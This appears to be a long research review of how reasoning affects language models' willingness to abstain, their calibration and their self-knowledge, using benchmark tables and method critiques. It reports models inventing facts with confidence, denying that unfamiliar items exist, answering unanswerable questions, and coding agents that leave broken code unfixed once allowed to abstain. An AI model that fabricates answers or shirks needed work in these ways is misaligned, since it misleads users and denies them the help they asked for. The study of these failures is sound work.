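GPT-5 mini moved in the opposite direction. At low effort it got 22.1% of the SimpleQA questions right and 40.6% wrong, and declined the remaining 37.3%. High effort raised the share of wrong answers by more than 15 points, with no consistent gain in accuracy. If the newly answered questions had the same ratio of right to wrong answers as those it answered at low effort, 15 points of errors would have come with about 8 points of right answers. This suggests that at low effort the model mostly declined questions it would get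 wrong, which is self-knowledge in the weak sense. With longer reasoning it answered many of them anyway, which looks like a lower threshold for answering. The result also contradicts the simplest form of learned hedging, in which longer traces lead to more abstention.

### Switching reasoning on

Zhao and colleagues also compared little or no reasoning with a short trace, using six models. On SimpleQA, the results were:

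| Model | Reasoning | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | Low | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | Minimal | 15.0% | 82.4% | 2.6% | 15% |
| GPT-5 mini | Low | 22.1% | 40.6% | 37.3% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% | 32% |
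| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 23.0% | 37.5% | 39.5% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 25.9% | 46.3% | 27.8% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 4.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 3.4% | 33.1% | 63.5% | 9% |

Three models declined more questions with reasoning and three declined fewer. Qwen3-8B changed the most, declining more than three times as many questions while the share it got right fell by only half a point. It got 3.8% right without reasoning, so at most 3.8% of the questions can have gone from right to declined, and at least 92% of its new abstentions replaced wrong answers.

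That figure is less impressive than it sounds. About 95% of the answers Qwen3-8B gave without reasoning were wrong, so withholding answers at random would also have removed mostly wrong ones. The same caution applies to Grok-3 mini's 93.1%.

The number of correct answers is better evidence. Qwen3-8B got about 30 of the 800 questions right without reasoning. With reasoning, it answered fewer questions but still got 26 right. If it had dropped answers at random, only about 13 of the original 30 would have remained. It may have chosen well which answers to withhold, or reasoning may have let it correctly answer some questions it had previously got wrong or declined, but the totals can't show which.

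For GPT-5, right answers doubled while wrong answers and abstentions both fell, so much of the gain came from answering better. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered far more questions with about the same selective accuracy. A lower threshold for answering would normally have reduced that accuracy on its own, so reasoning must have improved the model's answers, its choice of which questions to answer, or both. GPT-5 mini's abstentions rose from 2.6% to 37.3% when it began to reason, then fell to roughly 22% or less at high effort, so longer reasoning does not consistently make models more or less cautious.

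The effect can also be small. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, a 2026 study of medical questions, switching on reasoning in Qwen models made them slightly less likely to abstain and slightly more accurate.

### How a trace can strengthen a first guess

Zhao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the traces of gpt-oss-20b. In one example, they asked what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research. At low effort, the model mentions 2011, 2012 and 2014 in its trace, then declines to answer. At high effort, it considers several other years and keeps returning to 2005. It then describes lists and a CV that supposedly confirm that year, and moves from expressing doubt to writing "I'm fairly sure it's 2005". The correct year is 1993. The model also falsely states in the trace that AAAI named its first fellows in 2001, which would rule out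 1993.

Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for existing beliefs. The long trace contains many phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure", but the model still answers. Doubt in a trace therefore doesn't always lead to abstention, even when the model is instructed to answer only if sure.

They also measured where the final wrong answer first appeared in the trace. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort, which they take as a sign that the model settles on wrong answers earlier. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer appeared after roughly three times as many tokens. It also recurred more often at high effort, as expected in a longer text. A comparison with right answers would be more informative, because a model that recalls a fact correctly may also mention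 it early and repeat it.

Separate attempts at a question can't reinforce one another in this way. When Zhao and colleagues sampled 15 answers to each question and took the most common one, the share of wrong answers fell for all five models, by 8 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Most of the improvement came from abstention. Among the SimpleQA questions that a single attempt got wrong but the vote did not, the most common answer was "I don't know" in 73.9% of cases for GPT-5 mini and 96.7% for Qwen3-8B.

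The voting rule favours abstention. If four attempts end in "I don't know" and the other 11 give 11 different years, the final answer is "I don't know". But scattered answers also indicate low confidence, which a single trace may not show.

### Whether reasoning can add knowledge

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why longer reasoning may not improve accuracy. They consider facts that cannot be worked out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday. Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model, T everything the model writes while reasoning and R its final response. The model's only source of information about A is its training, T comes entirely from M, and R depends only on the question and T. For any given question, it follows that

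I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Reasoning can lose information about the answer or make it easier to use, but it can't create any. If there are m equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate, counting abstentions as errors:

P(R ≠ A) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

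If a birthday could be any of 365 dates, a model with no information about it must fail at least 88% of the time, however long it reasons. This lower bound is loose, since a blind guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time.

The theorem limits what a model can know about the birthday, but it is much less of a limit on whether the model can know that it doesn't know. Suppose a model has stored 500 of 1,000 birthdays and has no information about the others. Reasoning can't get it many more than 500 right answers, but the model's parameters do contain information about which birthdays it has stored. When the model tries to recall a birthday several times, it may get the same date each time if the birthday is stored and different guesses if it isn't. By noticing the difference, the model could answer the 500 it knows and decline the rest. If it had previously answered all 1,000, reasoning would have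 greatly improved its self-knowledge without teaching it any birthdays.

Such self-knowledge is still limited, because reasoning can at best bring the model's confidence to the level justified by everything its parameters contain. If the training data repeated a wrong date many times, and the model learned nothing that conflicted with it, more reasoning would produce the same date with the same confidence.

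Zhao and colleagues note that the theorem does not predict how willing a model is to answer. It also does not apply when a model can get new information. On 200 difficult research questions, giving GPT-5 mini more computation and a search tool raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

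### Reasoning as an aid to recall

A model may have stored a fact but fail to produce it when it answers immediately. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model, without reasoning first, could usually supply it when given the passage where it originally appeared. For the fact to count as known, the model also had to correctly answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which reversed its direction. For example, a model might have to name the club where Oasis first played, and the band that first played at that club.

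The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most a fifth of those that were not stored. One would expect this if reasoning mainly helps models retrieve facts they have already stored, and it agrees with the theorem.

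To investigate how reasoning improves accuracy, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with the repeated sentence and 27.9% with ordinary traces. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra computation was useful regardless of the trace's content. The benefit of repetition peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

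The content of the traces also helped. The researchers extracted the related facts from each trace, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning, measured by how often at least one of many attempts was right. For example, the model at first gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but answered correctly after listing the earlier kings.

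The same process can mislead the model. On the corrected SimpleQA, 41.4% of traces containing only true facts ended in the right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces containing at least one false fact. Harder questions may cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question. The invented date in the Mylopoulos trace is the kind of error they describe.

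These results make abstention counts harder to interpret. If a model declines a question after short reasoning and answers it correctly after long reasoning, both choices may have been sensible. If a long search finds nothing, the model may not know the answer, or it may have searched poorly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that reasoning models don't search their memory as well as they could by default, and that further training improves their recall.

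Gekhman and colleagues' repeated sentence could also help distinguish between the two explanations, because it adds computation without expressing doubt. If it made a model better at choosing which questions to decline, learned phrases of doubt could not be the cause.

### Results from larger models

Much of the gain in accuracy comes from the first step up in reasoning. On the original AA-Omniscience test by Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 got 28.1% of the questions right with minimal effort, 37.4% with low, 38.9% with medium and 40.7% with high. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models, got 77%, 78% and 79% right at its three highest settings on version 1.1 of the test. Its net scores, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, were 64, 65 and 67, so it got about 13%, 13% and 12% wrong. It declined or only partly answered the remaining 9–10%. After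 rounding, these differences are too small to show a change in willingness to answer.

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, collected a much larger set of questions from Arabic Wikipedia. They tested gpt-oss-120B at three effort levels on about 150,000 of the facts, asking about each in both Arabic and English. For the Arabic questions, the results were:

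| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 17.9% | 80.8% | 1.3% |
| Medium | 370 | 21.6% | 75.9% | 2.5% |
| High | 1,499 | 23.8% | 73.6% | 2.6% |

Abstention doubled between low and high effort, but from a very low level. In English, it rose from 1.3% to 2.3%. Wrong answers fell by 7.2 points and right answers rose by 5.9, so most of the improvement came from answering correctly more often. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the smaller gpt-oss-20b abstained less at high effort. The instructions may partly explain the difference. Aijaz and colleagues asked only for a concise answer, without inviting the model to decline, so it rarely abstained at low effort and had little room to abstain less.

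The high-effort figures also leave out many attempts. Even with a limit of 8,000 tokens, 48.9% of high-effort attempts ran out of tokens before the reasoning ended, compared with 0.14% at medium effort. On the Arabic facts the model did not know, the share was 62.5%. If even a tenth of the unfinished attempts would have ended in "I don't know", the abstention rate over all attempts would be more than twice as high.

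Counting unfinished attempts as abstentions would create the opposite problem. In *Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), a model at high effort with a strict budget of 4,000 tokens returned no answer to 80.54% of mathematics questions. Letting it run past the limit reduced this to 32.00% and raised accuracy by 43 points, so most of the apparent abstentions were on questions the model could answer correctly with more tokens.

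Aijaz and colleagues also describe a check that samples one answer at low effort and continues only if it matches the answer key. In Arabic, this greatly reduced gpt-oss-120B's wrong answers, to 3.5%. A model in use would not have the answer key, so the check does not measure self-knowledge.

At its default setting, gpt-oss-120B wrote an average of 412 reasoning tokens on Arabic facts it did not know and 210 on those it did. The length of the reasoning was a sign of whether the model knew the fact, but the model still answered nearly every question.

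Whether a model admitted not knowing a fact also depended on the language. Qwen3.6-35B, another reasoning model, expressed ignorance at least once in eight attempts on 70.1% of the facts it did not know in Arabic, but on only 21.4% of those it did not know in English. A fact counted as unknown if the model got it right in fewer than a quarter of its attempts. A difference this large suggests that the model has learned to admit ignorance more readily in Arabic than in English.

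## Tests on questions that have no answer

When a question has no answer, a model should abstain however much it knows. Both explanations predict that reasoning will make models abstain more often on such questions. In most tests so far, though, models that reason have abstained less often than models that don't, or about as often.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions. Some of the unanswerable questions concern things nobody knows, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others have answers that changed after the models were trained, leave out a necessary detail or don't make clear what the user wants. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in existing test problems, so a model might be given only "How much did she earn in total?" They kept the original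 problems for comparison.

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. On a sample, its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. Its instructions define abstention broadly enough to include replying that leopards don't have wings when asked "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" The judge's input also included a label showing whether the question called for abstention. If the judge relied on that label, the results would overstate how well the models chose when to abstain.

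To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often on unanswerable questions. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. In those subjects, s1.1 answered more of the answerable questions correctly than its ordinary version did, but it often made up a number when a problem was missing one.

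The researchers also cut off s1.1's reasoning at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With longer reasoning, the model was more accurate, but it abstained less often on one set of flawed math problems, and its abstention did not improve on another. R1 behaved similarly, while changing o1's effort setting gave mixed results.

When the judge read the reasoning traces as well as the final answers, it found more cases where a model expressed uncertainty but answered anyway. Counting these as abstentions would have caught more of the flawed questions but produced more false alarms on sound ones. The increase in false alarms would have been especially large for s1.1, which learned to write "Wait" and criticise its own work, so some of the doubt in its traces looks like habit.

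### What precision adds

Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because precision was generally high. The models seldom abstained when they should have answered, so most of their failures came from answering when they should have abstained.

A fall in recall doesn't show that a model has become worse at recognising flawed questions. Suppose an ordinary model sees 100 flawed and 100 sound questions, and abstains on 60 of the flawed ones and 5 of the sound ones. Its recall is 60% and its precision 92%. After reasoning training, it abstains on 40 flawed questions and 2 sound ones. Recall has dropped to 40%, but precision has risen to 95%. d' has hardly changed, from 1.9 to 1.8, so the model has mostly become more willing to answer.

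High precision can be misleading too. *Knowing When to Abstain* removed key details from medical questions and asked human annotators whether abstaining was then appropriate. The models' abstentions had a precision of 71.43% and a recall of 13.16%. The paper concludes that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily, but the annotators thought abstention appropriate for 77.55% of the questions, so a model that abstained at random would have had a precision of about 78%. The three percentages fit a sample of just 49 questions with 7 abstentions, 5 of them appropriate, which is too few to show whether the models chose well.

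### Reasoning training in newer models

The models in AbstentionBench are old, and only two of them allowed a direct comparison. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4. They used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, which includes primary-school mathematics problems with one number removed. They warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was.

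The ordinary models were better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others correctly, and the reverse was true of the reasoning models. The difference between the two kinds of model was large, but it overstates how much abstention suffered, because some of it must come from reasoning training also raising accuracy on answerable questions.

Reasoning models also tended to write more on questions they should have declined. Four of them averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones. Yet they typically noted within the first quarter of the trace that something was missing. Human volunteers spent about the same time on both kinds of question and abstained more reliably than the models. But the humans had an advantage because they saw examples first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models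 had to decline in their own words.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four reasoning models with a reward for stopping once they had noticed the gap:

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here a is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that first mentions missing information in sentence 10, writes 30 more sentences and then abstains scores about 0.63. If it had stopped after two more sentences, it would have scored 0.92.

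This training raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 14.7% on average and made traces 44% shorter. But abstention also rose when the researchers rewarded only correct responses, which for an unanswerable question meant abstaining. Those models still wrote 1,170 tokens on unanswerable questions, so they had learned to abstain without reasoning much less. The increase in abstention probably came from practice on flawed questions, which made up about 60% of the training set. The efficiency reward mainly shortened the traces, and it reduced accuracy on answerable questions less than a simple length penalty did.

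### Switching thinking on and off

Separately trained versions of a model can differ in more than reasoning, so models with a thinking mode that users can switch on or off allow a cleaner comparison. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 13 such models in *DECLINECRAFT*, using questions about the video game Minecraft. They based 700 answerable questions on wiki pages from before April 2025, and 300 unanswerable ones on items and features that first appeared in the wiki later.

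One question asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the item was too new for the models to know about. Thakur and colleagues count a response as correct only if the model admits it doesn't have the answer. Qwen3 32B, with thinking on, instead replied that the armour was not a recognised item and so provided 0 points. The researchers call this kind of failure premise denial.

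When the models had no documents to consult, thinking lowered correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for eight models, and no model improved significantly. When the models received five passages from the older wiki pages, thinking raised correct abstention by 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by 11.6 points for the other seven, an average change of −0.9 points across all the models.

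The published rates also allow a rough estimate of d', which here measures how well a model's choice to answer separates answerable from unanswerable questions:

| Model | Passages | Thinking | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | Off | 45.0% | 69.9% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | On | 6.7% | 95.9% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Five | Off | 87.7% | 78.7% | 2.0 |
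| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Five | On | 73.7% | 96.0% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | None | Off | 49.0% | 76.6% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | None | On | 11.4% | 88.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Five | Off | 44.7% | 99.1% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | Five | On | 60.5% | 98.0% | 2.3 |

Without passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash could barely tell answerable from unanswerable questions in either mode, and thinking led it to answer nearly all of them. With passages, thinking again made it answer more often. It correctly declined fewer unanswerable questions, but it distinguished the two kinds slightly better. For Qwen3-30B with passages, thinking mostly made the model decline more often. Its two d' values are imprecise because it declined only about 6 and 14 of the 700 answerable questions in the two modes.

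Without passages, thinking seems to have removed what little discrimination Qwen3-30B had, but this depends on whether premise denials count as abstentions. Across the 13 models, 54.6% of the abstentions lost to thinking became denials, and Thakur and colleagues report that counting denials as abstentions changes their finding about thinking. Many of these denials would probably have counted as abstentions under AbstentionBench. Not counting them makes more sense for studying self-knowledge, because a model that has never come across copper horse armour has grounds to say that it doesn't recognise the name, but not that the item doesn't exist. However, the instructions did not mention that the game might contain newer items, and a model told this might have been less likely to deny that they exist.

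Thinking has had mixed effects in video tests too. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, created 1,404 pairs of questions about simulated physical events, such as balls falling through pegs. One question in each pair has an answer. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question itself is faulty. Their score is

accuracy × max(0, R − F)

where R is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains and F is the share of answerable ones. A model that abstains equally often on both gets zero, so general caution earns nothing.

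Thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 34% to 49%, while its false abstention rate rose only from 0.9% to 1.5%. The model's score rose from 0.199 to 0.292. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL did worse than the ordinary version, abstaining on 29% of unanswerable questions instead of 38%, and both versions had a false abstention rate of 1.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on about 30% of unanswerable questions whether or not its reasoning budget was low.

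With thinking turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash became much less likely to abstain on the Minecraft questions and more likely to abstain on the videos. If thinking simply made the model more cautious or bolder in general, both abstention rates would have moved in the same direction.

### Longer reasoning about things that don't exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models on more than 62,000 invented terms and names. Each recombines parts of real ones, as in "entermolecule chemistry", and none appears in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any information a model gives about such a term, other than that it doesn't seem to exist, is a hallucination.

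The reasoning models hallucinated more than most of the others. A version of DeepSeek-R1 supplied a meaning for 67% of the invented terms in one subset, compared with 11% for Qwen 2.5 7B. However, Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, supplied one for 87%. Since these are not versions of the same model, differences in general training could account for much of the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen.

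When Jung and Gonen raised gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to medium, the share of made-up terms for which it supplied a meaning fell from 55% to 41%. When they asked for a place associated with the term, the share for which it named one fell from 73% to 44%. These figures include only responses that reached a final answer, and at higher effort the model often ran out of tokens first. The true improvement is smaller if many of the unfinished responses would have ended in an invented answer.

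In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 200 reports of software bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 61.5% of cases at low reasoning effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the rise could be due to chance. Changing the instructions had a much larger effect than adding reasoning.

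### Permission to abstain

Gloaguen and colleagues' main experiment gave GPT-5.4 mini bug reports for code that was already fixed. With only the bug report, the model left the code alone in 60.5% of cases. When they told it to reproduce the bug before fixing it, the rate fell to 47.5%. When they added that it should make no changes if there was nothing to fix, the rate rose to 88.5%. Permission to leave the code unchanged seems to have helped more than advice to check for the bug.

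The same permission to abstain made the agent too passive when code still needed fixing. In 150 other tests, an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug properly. GPT-5.4 mini made no changes in 77.3% of these cases when given only the bug report, and in 93.6% when also permitted to abstain. It left broken code alone more often than working code, although the failed patches may have looked convincing. The instruction made the agent less willing to act without making it better at judging when action was needed.

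Permission to abstain worked better in the video tests. Without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 30% of unanswerable questions and 1.5% of answerable ones. When Pramono and colleagues told it to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the figures rose to 83% and 4.2%. The model could evidently recognise most of the unanswerable questions but had been answering many of them anyway. The same instruction nearly removed the difference between the two versions of Qwen3-VL, which then scored 0.446 with thinking and 0.441 without. Thinking had apparently reduced that model's inclination to abstain more than its ability to recognise unanswerable questions.

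AbstentionBench tested a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question) that listed situations in which the model should not answer directly. The prompt made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, with little loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues consider it useful but doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

### A learned urge to answer

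The drop in abstention that many of these comparisons found suggests that models learn a tendency to answer rather than a general habit of hedging. Kirichenko and colleagues found a likely source in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the early stages, which used example responses and human preferences, then fell after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check. If every training problem has an answer, a model is never rewarded for pointing out that a question has none.

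Models also often seem to have the information they need to abstain. Reasoning models mention early in their traces that a number is missing. When Jung and Gonen asked gpt-oss-20b at low effort whether invented terms existed, it wrongly treated only 4% as real, but when they asked what the terms meant, it supplied a meaning for 55%. Pramono and colleagues could often tell from a model's internal activity whether a video question was answerable, even when the model answered confidently.

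A tendency to answer flawed questions doesn't rule out learned hedging on hard ones, because the two may call for different skills. A careful reader needs no self-knowledge to notice that a mathematics problem lacks a number, as with the dog's missing weight. Recognising copper horse armour as unfamiliar is much closer to self-knowledge, because the model has to detect a gap in what it has learned. Invented terms resemble the horse armour in this respect. Jung and Gonen found that abstention rates on invented terms correlated strongly with rates on rare real terms (0.78) but only weakly with rates on common ones (0.31).

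Models can be good at one of these skills and poor at the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 58% of the faulty questions about chaotic events (such as one about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear) but on only 10% of those where the video stopped too early. In AbstentionBench, recall ranged from nearly perfect on questions about unknowable facts to almost zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details.

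Reasoning can make the same model abstain more on one set of questions and less on another. It made Qwen3-14B decline more of Zhao and colleagues' factual questions. On Thakur and colleagues' unanswerable Minecraft questions, without passages to consult, the model's correct abstention fell from 40.3% to 15.6% when thinking was on. Differences in instructions and scoring may explain part of the contrast, especially since many of the lost abstentions became premise denials. Still, reasoning can lead a model to admit it doesn't know about an obscure award and yet make a confident claim about an item it has never come across.

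## Studies of stated confidence

Asking a model how sure it is gives a graded measure of confidence instead of a choice between answering and declining. Researchers can use this measure to test separately how reasoning affects calibration and discrimination. Several studies report only calibration, which partly explains why their findings disagree.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

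Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model had to work through a question step by step, assess its own thinking, and choose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). The ordinary models also reasoned, but they backtracked and reconsidered less. Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence on their own, so the researchers added a sentence to their reasoning traces to prompt the assessment.

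The researchers report that the reasoning models had better ECE, Brier scores and AUROC than their counterparts in 33 of 36 settings, each of which paired one model with one of six question sets. Their tables contain a fourth exception, a set of mathematics questions on which R1-Distill-Qwen had a worse ECE (0.105) than its counterpart (0.094). The main tables also give the same 24 figures, to three decimal places, for QwQ and for Qwen3 with thinking on, so one row is probably a copying error. The duplicated row probably belongs to QwQ, because it gives an accuracy of 76.8% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, while Qwen3 got 74.2% in two follow-up tests.

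In the follow-up tests, the models instead expressed their confidence with either the phrase alone or a plain number. The table shows results on TriviaQA and leaves out the doubtful row.

| Ordinary → reasoning | Form of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | Ten levels | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | Phrase | 0.099 → 0.059 | 0.756 → 0.762 |
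| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | Number | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.735 → 0.806 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | Ten levels | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | Phrase | 0.077 → 0.080 | 0.713 → 0.777 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | Number | 0.103 → 0.080 | 0.782 → 0.832 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | Phrase | 0.169 → 0.079 | 0.673 → 0.778 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | Number | 0.238 → 0.169 | 0.739 → 0.808 |

With ten confidence levels, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was about a third of Qwen2.5's, but its AUROC was only 0.013 higher. When Yoon and colleagues resampled the questions, AUROC varied by about 0.02, so the AUROC gain could be due to chance. The improvement was mostly a shift in the overall level of confidence, which learned hedging could also cause. Qwen2.5 chose one of the top two levels for more than 80% of its answers, whereas R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range.

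GLM-Z1's AUROC was 0.102 higher than GLM-4's, equivalent to a rise in d' from about 0.64 to 1.08. A shift in the overall level of confidence could not produce that gain alone. The gain did not depend on better answers either. On NonambigQA, another set of factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.643 to 0.721 even though GLM-Z1 got 57% right and GLM-4 got 64%.

These conclusions depend on the form of the confidence rating. When models gave plain numbers instead of choosing one of ten levels, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE hardly improved but its AUROC rose by 0.071, the reverse of the result with levels. GLM-Z1's AUROC advantage over GLM-4 halved, mainly because GLM-4 did much better with numbers. GLM-4 evidently had information about its answers that its choice of level did not convey. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports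 that the confidence models stated in one format had a correlation of only 0.126 with the confidence they stated in another.

R1-Distill-Qwen's small advantage with ten levels also disappeared at the recommended randomness setting, where its AUROC was 0.767 and Qwen2.5's was 0.769. Yoon and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5 benefits unfairly from using only two levels, but merging several levels into two creates ties, which lower AUROC unless the finer distinctions were worse than chance.

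### Confidence as the trace unfolds

Yoon and colleagues also stopped each trace at every tenth of its length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.689 with no reasoning to 0.782 with the full trace. For GLM-Z1 and EXAONE-Deep, it rose by about 0.026 on average with each additional tenth of the trace. The ordinary models showed no comparable rise.

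This is better evidence that reasoning adds self-knowledge, because it compares each model with itself. But the trend implies that GLM-Z1 began close to chance, well below the 0.675 of its ordinary counterpart. A model trained to reason at length may be unusually bad at rating its confidence when it has to answer immediately, so some of the gain may have only restored an ability that the ordinary model already had.

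The researchers then gave the ordinary models three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces as examples. Without further training, GLM-4's AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796 and its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029. The starting figure comes from a version of the test that asked for confidence in a second turn, which usually gave worse results. Compared with the one-turn test, GLM-4 still gained 0.121, but Qwen2.5's gain shrank from 0.070 to 0.015. Reasoning this way can clearly help an ordinary model judge its answers, though how much varies between models.

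Yoon and colleagues forced the models to reason for longer by adding "Wait" to the end of their traces, and found no consistent improvement in the Brier score on NonambigQA. They suggest that the quality of reasoning matters more than its quantity. The result also counts against the simplest form of learned hedging, in which each "Wait" makes a model slightly less confident in every answer. The models were overconfident on these questions, so hedging of that kind would have improved their Brier scores. Phrases of doubt do seem to affect the level of confidence, since removing them from R1-Distill-Qwen's traces made it more overconfident without lowering its AUROC.

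### Factual questions that models usually get wrong

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested some of the same models and reached a less favourable conclusion. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on examples of reasoning, and with Skywork-OR1, which received reinforcement learning on top of that.

On mathematics, science and logic problems, reasoning training usually improved both calibration and discrimination. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.217 and an AUROC of 0.798, compared with 0.411 and 0.603 for Qwen2.5. On SimpleQA, its ECE was worse (0.702 vs. 0.623) and its AUROC was about the same (0.611 vs. 0.615). On FreshQA, which includes questions with false premises, its ECE was also worse, but its AUROC was slightly better.

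The reasoning models also rarely declined to answer factual questions. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, Qwen2.5-32B gave no definite answer 2,492 times, R1-Distill-Qwen 76 times and Skywork-OR1 63 times. DeepSeek-R1 did so 81 times, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Qwen2.5-32B often declined even though the instructions asked for a best guess.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that small reasoning models may be less able to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Qwen2.5 seems to have declined the right questions, since R1-Distill-Qwen got only 3.7% of them right, compared with 17.5% of the questions that the ordinary and reasoning models all attempted.

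R1-Distill-Qwen's stated confidence barely reflected this difference. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, R1-Distill-Qwen was about 82% confident on the shared questions and 75% on those Qwen2.5 had declined. DeepSeek-R1's confidence fell more, from about 66% on the questions it shared with DeepSeek-V3 to 49% on those V3 had declined, while its accuracy fell from 34.6% to 11.4%.

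R1-Distill-Qwen was more willing than Qwen2.5 to answer SimpleQA questions, but it may also have been worse at judging its answers, despite the similar AUROCs. The researchers calculated AUROC only on attempted questions, and Qwen2.5 had declined many of the questions it was least likely to get right. This made the right and wrong answers it did give harder to tell apart. If Qwen2.5 had been required to answer every question and rate its confidence, it might have had a higher AUROC than R1-Distill-Qwen.

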